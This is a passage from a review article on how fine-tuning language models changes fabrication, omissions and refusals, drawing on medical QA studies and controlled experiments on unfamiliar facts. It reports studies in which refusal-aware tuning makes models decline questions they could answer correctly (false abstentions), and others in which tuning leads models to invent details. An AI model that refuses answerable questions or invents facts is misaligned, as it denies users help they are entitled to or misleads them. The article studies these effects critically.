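The rise of 2.6 percentage points therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +12 points. A paired test would be more appropriate, since both models answered the same questions, but the rise would still not be statistically significant. It amounts to about four answers out of 140, and even if tuning had introduced errors into four answers and removed them from none, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. Omissions fell by 32 points, with an interval from about 22 to 42, which excludes zero.

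Med-PaLM's individual claims may have been no less reliable than Flan-PaLM's, even though the share of answers with incorrect content rose from 16.1% for Flan-PaLM to 18.7% for Med-PaLM. The raters recorded whether an answer contained any incorrect content, so longer answers were more likely to be marked as flawed. If every claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, 18% more claims per answer would be enough to produce the rise. If Med-PaLM's answers had more than 18% more claims, its average claim was more accurate than Flan-PaLM's. The large fall in potential harm suggests that omissions had caused much of the danger in Flan-PaLM's answers.

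Results for later medical models are mixed. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, a fine-tuned version of a newer base model, PaLM 2. Physicians compared its answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers written by other physicians. They judged that the model's answer omitted more information in 6.3% of pairs and the physician's in 64.0%. But they found more inaccurate or irrelevant content in the model's answer in 26.6% of pairs and in the physician's in 14.1%. Inaccuracy or irrelevance was the only one of nine criteria on which they did not favour the model. Longer answers would produce this pattern, but a comparison with physicians cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

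MedGemma, a more recent medical model from Google, allows a more direct comparison because its developers tested it against the general model it came from, Gemma 3. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, three physicians rated the answers to each question and found factual inaccuracies in 18.5% of Gemma 3 4B's answers and 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's. The change is about as large as Med-PaLM's but in the opposite direction. The developers caution that raters apply such judgments differently.

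### The Mayo Clinic study of Gemini

The second study is *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, which Mayo Clinic researchers published in July 2026. Two experts in postoperative care wrote 600 questions and answers based on discharge instructions and patient leaflets. The team used 450 to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept 150 as a validation set to compare settings. They trained only small added modules, as with LoRA.

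They then tested the base and tuned models, each with and without retrieval, on 150 further questions. Of these, 100 were about routine recovery, 20 described emergencies, and 30 had nothing to do with surgery. Three clinicians marked each answer correct or incorrect without being told which configuration had produced it, and the majority verdict was used. They also rated completeness from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it a hallucination score from 1 (no unsupported content) to 5 (severe unsupported content).

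| | Base model | Tuned | Base with retrieval | Tuned with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions answered correctly, of 120 | 102 | 109 | 110 | 116 |
| Off-topic questions declined, of 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Mean completeness (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Mean hallucination score (1–5) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Mean length in words | 561.5 | 105.3 | 113.4 | 145.3 |

The fine-tuned answers were more complete, less prone to fabrication and less than a fifth as long. If fine-tuning alone caused these improvements, they would be strong evidence against a trade-off between grounding and answer quality, but much of the improvement may have other causes.

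#### Refusals and clinical accuracy

Overall accuracy rose from 68% to 92.7%, a gain of 37 correct answers. Thirty of those were refusals of off-topic questions. The prompts for the other three configurations included instructions to decline unrelated questions, with wording to use. The base model received only the question, with no instruction to stick to surgery, so its answers to unrelated questions were hardly failures.

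The 30 off-topic questions and 20 emergencies also appeared word for word in the validation set. The model did not train on them, but the team chose its settings partly by how well it handled them. The base model with retrieval declined 27 of the 30 off-topic questions with similar instructions and no tuning, so little tuning was needed to refuse them. The Mayo Clinic researchers attribute the refusals mainly to the instructions, not to a general ability to recognise the limits of the task.

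That leaves a gain of seven correct answers on the 120 clinical questions, which was not statistically significant. In a paired comparison, the odds ratio is the number of questions only the tuned model got right divided by the number only the base model got right. The published ratio of 1.8 and the difference of seven imply that tuning fixed 16 wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong. The p-value is then about 0.23 before adjusting for multiple comparisons, and at least 0.99 after the adjustment the researchers used.

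Even this modest gain may overstate the tuned model's advantage. The training answers, the retrieval library and the reference answers all came from the same source materials. Hospitals can differ on when to remove a drain or resume exercise, for example, so the base model could lose marks for advice that another hospital would accept. No clinical test question duplicated a training question, but some were close paraphrases. The average test question was about as close in meaning to its nearest training question (similarity score 0.822) as the training questions were to one another (0.820).

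The researchers also repeated the analysis on the 93 questions where all three raters agreed about every configuration. The base model got 34 of these wrong and the tuned model got four wrong. Off-topic questions could account for up to 30 of the base model's errors. If they account for all 30, each model made four errors on the clinical questions in this group.

#### Length, completeness and fabrication

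Tuning probably caused little of the drop in length, since the base model with retrieval wrote answers almost as short. Scripted refusals are not the main cause either, since the average still fell from 609 words for the base model to 123 for the tuned one on the 100 routine questions alone.

Comparing the two configurations with retrieval is a fairer test of tuning, because both used the same retrieval system and had safety instructions in their prompts. Tuning increased the average answer length from 113 to 145 words. The published figures imply that it corrected six clinical answers and made none incorrect, though this difference was not significant after statistical correction. Completeness and the hallucination score barely changed. There is no sign in this comparison that tuning made the model vaguer.

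The larger changes in the table, between the base model and the tuned model without retrieval, are harder to interpret because the averages include the off-topic questions. If the reference answer to such a question was a refusal, the base model would have scored badly on both measures for answering it. The 30 off-topic questions were a fifth of the test, so a three-point gap on them would produce the entire rise in completeness, from 3.9 to 4.5. A four-point gap on the hallucination scale would produce 0.8 of the one-point fall. The base model's median hallucination score was already 1, so the judge found no unsupported content in at least half of its answers.

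Length could also have affected the scores directly. A 560-word answer is likely to contain true statements that a short reference answer lacks, and a judge that compares the two may treat those statements as unsupported. The clinicians may also have guessed which configuration they were rating, based on the length of the answers and the stock phrases in the refusals. The researchers acknowledge this and add that busy clinicians may simply prefer concise answers.

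A clinician who scored the same answers also recorded a fall in the hallucination score, from 2.3 to 1.4, so the fall was not just a result of using a model as the judge. The rank correlation between the clinician's and the model judge's hallucination scores, where 1 means the same ordering, was 0.90 for the base model but only 0.73 for the tuned one.

Although the answers were shorter, their estimated reading level on the routine questions rose from about US grade 10.5 to grade 11.5. US health bodies recommend a sixth- to eighth-grade level for patients.

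#### Were the remaining errors vague or overcautious?

The raters marked wrong doses, answers too vague to use and unnecessary refusals all as incorrect. Their marks therefore don't show whether the tuned model gave vague answers to clinical questions or declined to answer them, which one would need to know to test the trade-off. The tuned model had 11 incorrect answers, so at most 9.2% of the clinical questions received an unusably vague answer or an unnecessary refusal. The base model had 18 incorrect answers, or 15%.

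Some caution escapes this limit. When a question depended on the patient's own arrangements, such as the date of an appointment, raters marked an answer correct if it acknowledged the missing information and referred the patient to the surgical team. That was reasonable, but it means that some deferrals count as correct answers. A correct answer could also leave out useful detail, which would show only in its completeness rating. The tuned model's lowest rating was 1.0, the worst possible, and the base model's was 1.7. (The paper labels these figures as ends of interquartile ranges, but a quarter of the answers cannot have scored 1.0 if the mean was 4.5.)

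The published figures imply that adding retrieval to the tuned model corrected 10 of the 11 errors and introduced three new ones. This is more consistent with errors caused by missing facts than with a habit of declining to answer, although a model may also decline because it lacks the facts.

The raters agreed less about the tuned model's answers (kappa 0.405) than about the base model's (0.623). The Mayo Clinic researchers suggest that the tuned model's answers were more conditional and therefore harder to mark. If so, the lower agreement would be weak evidence of hedging. But kappa also tends to fall when nearly all the answers are correct, as they were here, so the lower figure may be unrelated to how the model phrased its advice.

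### Retrieval without fine-tuning

A German study shows that retrieval can reduce fabrication and shorten answers without fine-tuning. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions about Germany's guideline on oral cancer. Five models answered them with and without retrieved passages from the guideline, under the same general instructions. Claude Sonnet 5, which comes from a different developer than any of the five, graded each answer against a reference answer without being told whether the model had received the passages.

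| Model | Accuracy (1–5), without and with retrieval | Answers with fabricated or contradicted content, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% |

Across the five models, the share of answers with fabricated content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average, with clear gains only for the three weaker models. Answers lost accuracy points for missing key information, so the models did not avoid fabrication merely by omitting what the question required. On 25 additional questions, the share with fabricated content fell from 32% to 1%.

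The answers also shrank from an average of 484 words to 264. Longer answers were more likely to contain a fabrication, so Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length. The gain in accuracy was then 0.48 points, about three-quarters of the original figure, and the odds of a fabrication with retrieval were still only 6% of the odds without it. The adjustment is probably too strict, because retrieval itself shortened the answers and some of its benefit may come from that.

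Length may likewise explain only part of the improvement in the Mayo Clinic study. Retrieval without tuning lowered the hallucination score from 2.3 to 1.4, nearly as much as tuning did. Both configurations also used the new prompt, so neither result measures the effect of retrieval or tuning alone.

The German results also show that it is hard to hide a model's identity from experts. Software removed the citations before three surgeons rated the answers, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time whether an answer had drawn on the guideline. The answers shown to the Mayo Clinic raters differed even more in length, so those raters may have had little trouble telling the base model from the others.

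The measured rate of fabrication depended heavily on who checked the answers and how. In an earlier round, reviewers found fabricated content in 1.3% to 11.3% of answers, depending on the system. A version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline had a rate of 7.3%, higher than three of the four models that had no access to outside sources. In the later round, the surgeons and the model judge found similar overall rates, 16.5% and 18.2%. Vollmer and colleagues rely on these later rates and consider them not comparable with the earlier ones. The surgeons could tell which answers had used the guideline, so their agreement with the judge does not prove that either was unbiased.

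### Comparing different models

A comparison of separate models seems to suggest the opposite, that fine-tuning causes fabrication. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points). The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible general–medical pairings. The paper concludes that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge rather than narrow optimisation.

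That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Let *M* be a medical model's score, *B* the score of the general model from which its developers built it, and *G* the score of some other general model. Then

$$M - G = (M - B) + (B - G)$$

Only *M* − *B* measures the effect of medical training. *B* − *G* is the gap between two general models, which may differ in size, age and original training data. The paper's medical models have included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, both adapted from Meta's LLaMA family, while its general models include Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. If *B* is much lower than *G*, a medical model can score far below the general model even if medical training raised its score.

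Testing one model before and after tuning removes *B* − *G*, but it isolates the effect of tuning only if everything else stays the same. The Mayo Clinic's base model shows how a change of prompt can distort the result. Researchers can correct a difference in prompts by rerunning the base model with the same prompt, but they cannot rerun PMC-LLaMA with Gemini's original training.

The tasks come from Med-HALT, a test that includes questions with no correct option and deliberately nonsensical questions. In other tasks, the model must give a medical paper's title from its database number, or its web address from its title. A model that invents a title has fabricated something, but that error is weak evidence of how it would advise a patient after surgery.

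*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a similar pattern but interprets it more cautiously. Apart from MedGemma-27B, which often ranked second, the medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper points out that the models also differed in architecture, scale of training and overall ability, so the results cannot show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. It also suggests that tuning might do harm, for example because the training data are too narrow for open-ended questions or because the model loses some of its general reasoning ability.

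A medical model can evidently trail the best general model by a wide margin and still be more accurate than the model it came from. In the 2025 paper, MedGemma's scores ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6% without special prompting. But when physicians compared the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with its base model, Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma had slightly fewer inaccurate answers. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so their results cannot be combined into a single estimate.

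## Training on unfamiliar facts: when a model invents and when it declines

The clinical studies measured how answers changed after tuning, but they could not establish why a tuned model invents one answer and withholds another. Closed-book experiments are better suited to that question. With no documents in the prompt, researchers can test beforehand which facts a model can already produce, then choose which facts to train on and what the training answers say. In these experiments, most of the damage comes from examples whose facts are new to the model, and the answers in those examples largely determine whether it later guesses or declines.

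### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Much of this work descends from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took a Google model, PaLM 2-S, before any fine-tuning, and questions built from the public database Wikidata, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find out which answers the model already had, they put each question to it 170 times. They used ten prompts, each with four solved examples of similar questions. From each prompt they took one "greedy" answer, which the model forms by always choosing the likeliest next token, and 16 answers with some randomness in the choice. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

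| Group | Greedy answers | Random answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The team built training sets of equal size with different proportions of facts unknown to the model. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training data, so a lower score meant that the model was making poorer use of what it knew before fine-tuning.

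The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the training set), when it could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and deleting them made little difference. After 50 epochs the model could reproduce every training answer, but its test accuracy had fallen, and the drop was largest when the training set held the most unknown facts.

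A simple regression summarises the results. If a training set has *N* examples, of which the model has learned *K* known and *U* unknown ones, its test accuracy in percent is roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

This accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. When half the training set is unknown, learning all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy with such a set fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. On seven kinds of question absent from training, the two effects had the same signs but were less than half as large (3.2 and −3.0). Learning where obscure places are can therefore make a model worse at naming company founders.

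When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell even on highly known test questions, from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training on "maybe known" facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Almost all of the difference came from better recall of other maybe known facts. A developer who kept only the examples that the base model always gets right would lose that benefit.

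Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers that had to match the reference exactly. They did not show that the same filtering works for long answers.

### How learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on the newer open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on other highly known facts held out of training. With the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% as the model picked up the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. The larger models behaved similarly. In these experiments, the drop therefore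 came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The paper compares three explanations. Training may give the model a habit of answering every question, even when it doesn't know the answer. New facts may compete with old ones for limited storage, or they may interfere specifically with old facts whose subjects have similar representations inside the model.

To separate these explanations, the team taught the 1.5-billion-weight model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact of both kinds. With a million new facts, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points for the spliced names and by at most 4 for the codes. A simple shortage of storage should have produced similar losses for both.

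The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each spliced name with pieces of code. They measured how closely the untuned model's representation of each kind resembled its representations of real cities, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The loss after learning 10,000 facts rose with the resemblance:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
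|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Spliced, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Spliced, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Spliced | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation *k*, and each possible answer *y* has a direction *u*_y. Suppose that one training step teaches the model that new subject *j* has answer *a*. The score of answer *y* for some old subject *h* then changes by

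$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, *ū* is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". A random code pushes just as hard toward "Greece", but its overlap with Milan is much smaller. The account predicts which facts are most at risk and does not predict exactly how many the model will lose.

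The evidence for interference is strong, but it does not fully rule out the habit explanation. Random codes look unlike ordinary questions, so a habit of guessing learned on them might not carry over to questions about real cities. The experiment also counts only facts that the model used to get right, so it does not show what happens on questions the model could never answer.

The proposed remedy is self-distillation. The team first trained the model for one epoch on known facts only and froze a copy of it, called the teacher. They then trained on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the teacher's:

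$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also rescales the probabilities. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that restrict the weights themselves, including LoRA, helped much less, so training only a few weights does not prevent the loss. Held-out accuracy ended between 78% and 84% with those methods, compared with 91% with self-distillation.

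A simpler option for a developer who does not want the model to learn new facts is to train only the attention layers. When the researchers did this, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94.1% of the new facts and its accuracy on the old ones dropped to 78.2%. This fits the view that facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward layers. However, attention-only tuning does not always work well, since it made the Greek document reader worse than no tuning at all.

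Accuracy fell less with ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. After standard tuning, its accuracy on held-out facts was 2.6 points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the highest level in any of the runs. It was 1.7 points below that peak after self-distillation and 0.9 points below after attention-only training. In the benchmark's comparisons, a model judge chose the untuned model's responses 38.8% of the time. It chose the tuned model's responses 50.5% of the time after standard tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

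Some invention seems to arise before fine-tuning begins. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. The models first learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. Their progress then stalled for a time nearly proportional to the number of people, while the attention layers formed the pathways that connect a name to its details. The models learned about individuals only after this stall, and they immediately began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people they had never encountered, although with less confidence than for people in the training data.

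Fine-tuning the biography models on new people erased much of what they had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data helped them recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Their attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network without attention layers showed the same forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues therefore place the damage in the feed-forward layers, which agrees with the later Qwen results. The timing differs from the PaLM and Qwen experiments, where the harm grew as the model learned the new facts. The biography models had only 44 million weights and were trained only on biographies, so they are a less reliable guide to how quickly a commercial model would forget.

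### What unfamiliar examples teach

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that a model cannot answer. They propose that a model can lower its training loss on a familiar example by connecting the question to something it has already learned. It cannot do this on an unfamiliar example, but it can still lower the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is the "blind guess".

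$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where *s*_i is the training answer to question *i*. For supervised fine-tuning, this is simply the mix of answers found among the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on that mix whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

In a hypothetical example of how the labels matter, a developer fine-tunes a model on six questions about dates. The model can already answer the first two, but the other four are about hospitals that did not appear in its earlier training data.

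| Question | Specific labels | Labels that admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Second World War end? | 1945 | 1945 |
| When did people first land on the Moon? | 1969 | 1969 |
| When did Marrow Street Hospital open? | 1921 | I don't know |
| When did Eastholt Clinic open? | 1934 | I don't know |
| When did Dunmere Infirmary open? | 1934 | I don't know |
| When did Calder Row Hospital open? | 1958 | I don't know |

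If each answer is a single token and the labels are specific years, the best blind guess gives 1934 a probability of 0.5 and the other two years 0.25 each, for an average loss of 1.04 on the four hospitals. Reserving half the probability for "I don't know" would halve the probability of every year and raise the loss to 1.73, so training pushes the model away from that answer even though every label is true. Asked about a fifth hospital, which opened in 1947, the model will name one of the three years and be wrong. If the labels are "I don't know" instead, the best blind guess gives that answer a probability of 1, and the loss is zero. The model then declines the question about the fifth hospital and can still date the Moon landing.

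Kang and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison with Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the untuned model and counting the wrong ones. They trained one copy of the model on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second copy, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, declined more often instead.

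The researchers trained a third copy of the model on just as many "I don't know" labels, but placed them at random. Its answers did not vary with familiarity. This control shows that a model learns when to refuse only if the labels depend on what it knows, however many refusals the training data contains.

In a more precise test with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were B half the time and C the other half. The tuned model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved toward an even split between B and C, but it still answered familiar questions correctly. Training with rewards instead of demonstrations produced the same pattern.

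Interference explains how a model loses answers it had, and the blind guess explains what it produces when it has no answer, so the two mechanisms are compatible. Together they suggest that if specialists write training data containing precise doses, dates and section numbers that the base model cannot connect to anything, the model may learn to supply such details whether or not it has them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account best covers wholly unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

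### The price of teaching refusal

Relabelling unknown examples as "I don't know" is an obvious remedy, and Gekhman and colleagues tried it on their half-unknown training set. Accuracy on the questions that the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and the share it answered fell from 100% to 58.7%. Multiplying the two figures gives the shares of all questions:

| Labels for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
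|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling reduced the model's correct answers by about 7 points and its wrong answers by about 35. This trade-off is favourable for most uses. Relabelling is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a correct one. It also removed the harm from long training, with accuracy on attempted questions still at 61.8% after 50 epochs.

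*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had already turned this idea into a general method, now often called refusal-aware tuning. The untuned model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, both sets keep their correct answers. Each answer is followed by a question asking whether the model is sure, and by the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to match the set. In a second version, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. The main version still trains the model on facts it does not know, so it may carry the risk that later experiments on PaLM and Qwen revealed.

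When a model could only answer or decline, Zhang and colleagues computed accuracy on just the questions it attempted. Models trained with R-Tuning did much better than the baselines on this measure, but it doesn't measure whether a model declines too often. They also ranked answers by confidence and scored how well the ranking placed correct answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning usually beat ordinary tuning on this score. One exception was a test with unfamiliar subject areas, where LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary tuning.

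In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that refusal-aware tuning cut overall accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They attribute the excess refusals to two conflicts in the training data.

The first conflict arises between similar questions. A model may represent "When did Eastholt Clinic open?" and "When did Dunmere Infirmary open?" almost identically, yet get one right, perhaps by luck, and the other wrong. The training data then keeps the correct answer and replaces the wrong one with "I don't know". This trains the model to both answer and refuse nearly the same input, and it starts refusing other questions it could have answered. The researchers searched the training data for such pairs and found many.

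The second conflict develops during training, because the labels are based on what the model could answer beforehand and training can make further answers available. Zhu and colleagues briefly tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions that it already answered well. Among the questions where it had given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability then rose on 69%. Those questions would still have been labeled "I don't know". The figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts any rise, however small. On TriviaQA, the corresponding share in their tests was between 12% and 23%.

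Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict. The model answers each open question ten times, and the answers are scored for correctness and for certainty, which is how similar they are to one another. CRaFT then uses the brief tuning on well-known questions as a trial run and discards any poorly answered question whose correctness score did not fall. It labels the least certain of the remaining poorly answered questions "I don't know". It keeps the original answers only for well-answered questions with high certainty.

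The TriviaQA results for Llama 3 8B show how much the choice of measure matters. The last two columns follow from the published shares of correct and wrong answers:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 66.8% |
| Original, told that it may decline | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary tuning | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% | 59.1% |
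| Refusal-aware tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 77.5% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 80.0% |

Refusal-aware tuning improved the model's accuracy by nearly 11 points on the measure used in *R-Tuning*, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by 21 points. Some of its refusals must have been false abstentions. The original model got 33.2% of the questions wrong, so even if the tuned model declined all of those, it also declined questions that the original had answered correctly, amounting to at least 8.2% of all questions.

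But refusal labels account for only part of the drop in correct answers. Ordinary tuning, which used no such labels, lowered the share of correct answers by almost 12 points and increased errors, as one would expect if the training set contained many unknown facts. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the same base model. Of the questions it had the knowledge for, the model correctly answered an average of 65.5% across three question sets when prompted with worked examples, and 61.5% after plain fine-tuning. The mix of training data probably also contributed, since Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every real answer in the refusal-aware runs.

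Across two models and four question sets, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than basic refusal-aware tuning in seven of the eight comparisons, and fewer wrong answers in seven. Selecting examples by certainty without the rehearsal step recovered some of the lost correct answers on TriviaQA, raising Llama 3's correct answers from 45.4% to 49.1%, but wrong answers also rose, from 13.2% to 18.0%.

Zhu and colleagues nonetheless rank CRaFT first on TriviaQA, using a measure they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it reduces to

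$$C - \frac{C_0}{W_0}\,W$$

where *C*₀ and *W*₀ are the original model's shares of correct and wrong answers. It is thus a penalty for errors that depends on the original model's accuracy. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA the penalty is about 2 points per wrong answer, and on Natural Questions about 0.7. With a penalty of 1 on TriviaQA, the untuned model would come first, with 33.6 points against 32.6 for CRaFT. On Natural Questions, simply telling Llama 3 that it could decline scored 5.0 by the researchers' own measure, and CRaFT scored 0.4. A prompt costs nothing to try, so a developer should test one before training a model to refuse.

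### Longer answers: removing doubtful claims or flagging them

A long answer may contain nine familiar facts and one unfamiliar one, so replacing it all with "I don't know" would discard mostly familiar content. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested two alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. Their main training set contained detailed answers that people wrote with the help of documents. They used GPT-4o to split the answers into claims, estimated Llama's uncertainty about each claim from the model's own probabilities, and treated the most uncertain quarter as unfamiliar.

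In the first approach, GPT-4o rewrote the training answers without the unfamiliar claims. The researchers then asked the tuned models for biographies and descriptions of little-known subjects, and measured the share of claims that were true. A model judge separately compared how helpful the answers were, and was told to ignore whether they were true. Removing unfamiliar claims made the answers more truthful and less helpful, and both changes were statistically significant. This is the clearest example of the hypothesised trade-off.

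However, training on unfamiliar detail did not reliably make answers more helpful. When the team increased the share of the original detailed training set from 10% to 100%, the proportion of true claims in biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%, and the helpfulness score fell from 22.1 to 15.6. That score compares each model with one tuned on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen responses, so it partly reflects how closely the answers match LIMA's style.

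The second approach, called UNIT, leaves the training answers intact and adds a closing section that lists the uncertain claims. Across all the training mixtures, Wu and colleagues found no significant change in the truthfulness or helpfulness of the main answer, so the method avoids the loss of detail. (The average conceals some large differences. With LIMA alone as the training data, true claims about little-known subjects fell from 77.4% to 67.6%.)

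The added warnings did little to help readers spot errors, so a reader would still have to check the claims that carried no warning. UNIT scored between 50.5% and 54.7% on the average of two rates, the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged. Random flagging scores 50%. The models had learned to report their uncertainty fairly well, scoring around 70% in many settings when judged against the uncertainty estimate itself. But that estimate was a poor predictor of whether a claim was true, and even the best possible cut-off would have scored only about 62%.

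### Two tests on narrow domains

The controlled experiments use general knowledge, and two smaller studies show what can happen with the kind of data an organisation might actually have.

The first is *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, whose 0% result on uncommonly named entities deserves a closer look. Its researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini, and picked out 39 functions and settings that were probably new to the model. Of these, 23 had names that suggest their purpose, such as "cancel_job", and 16 did not, such as "test_cache". The model had to describe each one. For those it described correctly, it then had to supply the name when given the task. The last column is a further test, in which it had to pick the right name from a list of similar ones:

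| Type of name | Tested | Described correctly | Then named correctly | Then picked from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests its purpose | 23 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Does not | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 0% is therefore zero out of three, and a model with a true success rate of 63% would still fail three times in a row one time in 20. The first stage is better evidence. The model could describe 20 of the 23 items with helpful names but only 3 of the 16 without, so most of its apparent knowledge of the library probably came from reading the names. The near-total failure on the list supports this, because the wrong options had plausible names too.

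This model also did not become terse or evasive. Its answers to the ordinary test questions averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. A model judge rated 44% of its answers as correct, 38% as correct with extra details and 18% as wrong, a class that included partly correct answers. The study has no comparable scores for the untuned model, so it cannot show whether tuning increased fabrication. The researchers also caution that 1,260 examples may be too few to teach new facts.

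The second study does include the untuned model. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) tuned Mistral 7B to advise students who want to study abroad. An older Google model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, generated the 2,274 training conversations, and nobody checked their facts. On 50 new questions, a model judging the answers blind preferred the original model's answer 46% of the time and the tuned model's 18%, with the rest tied.

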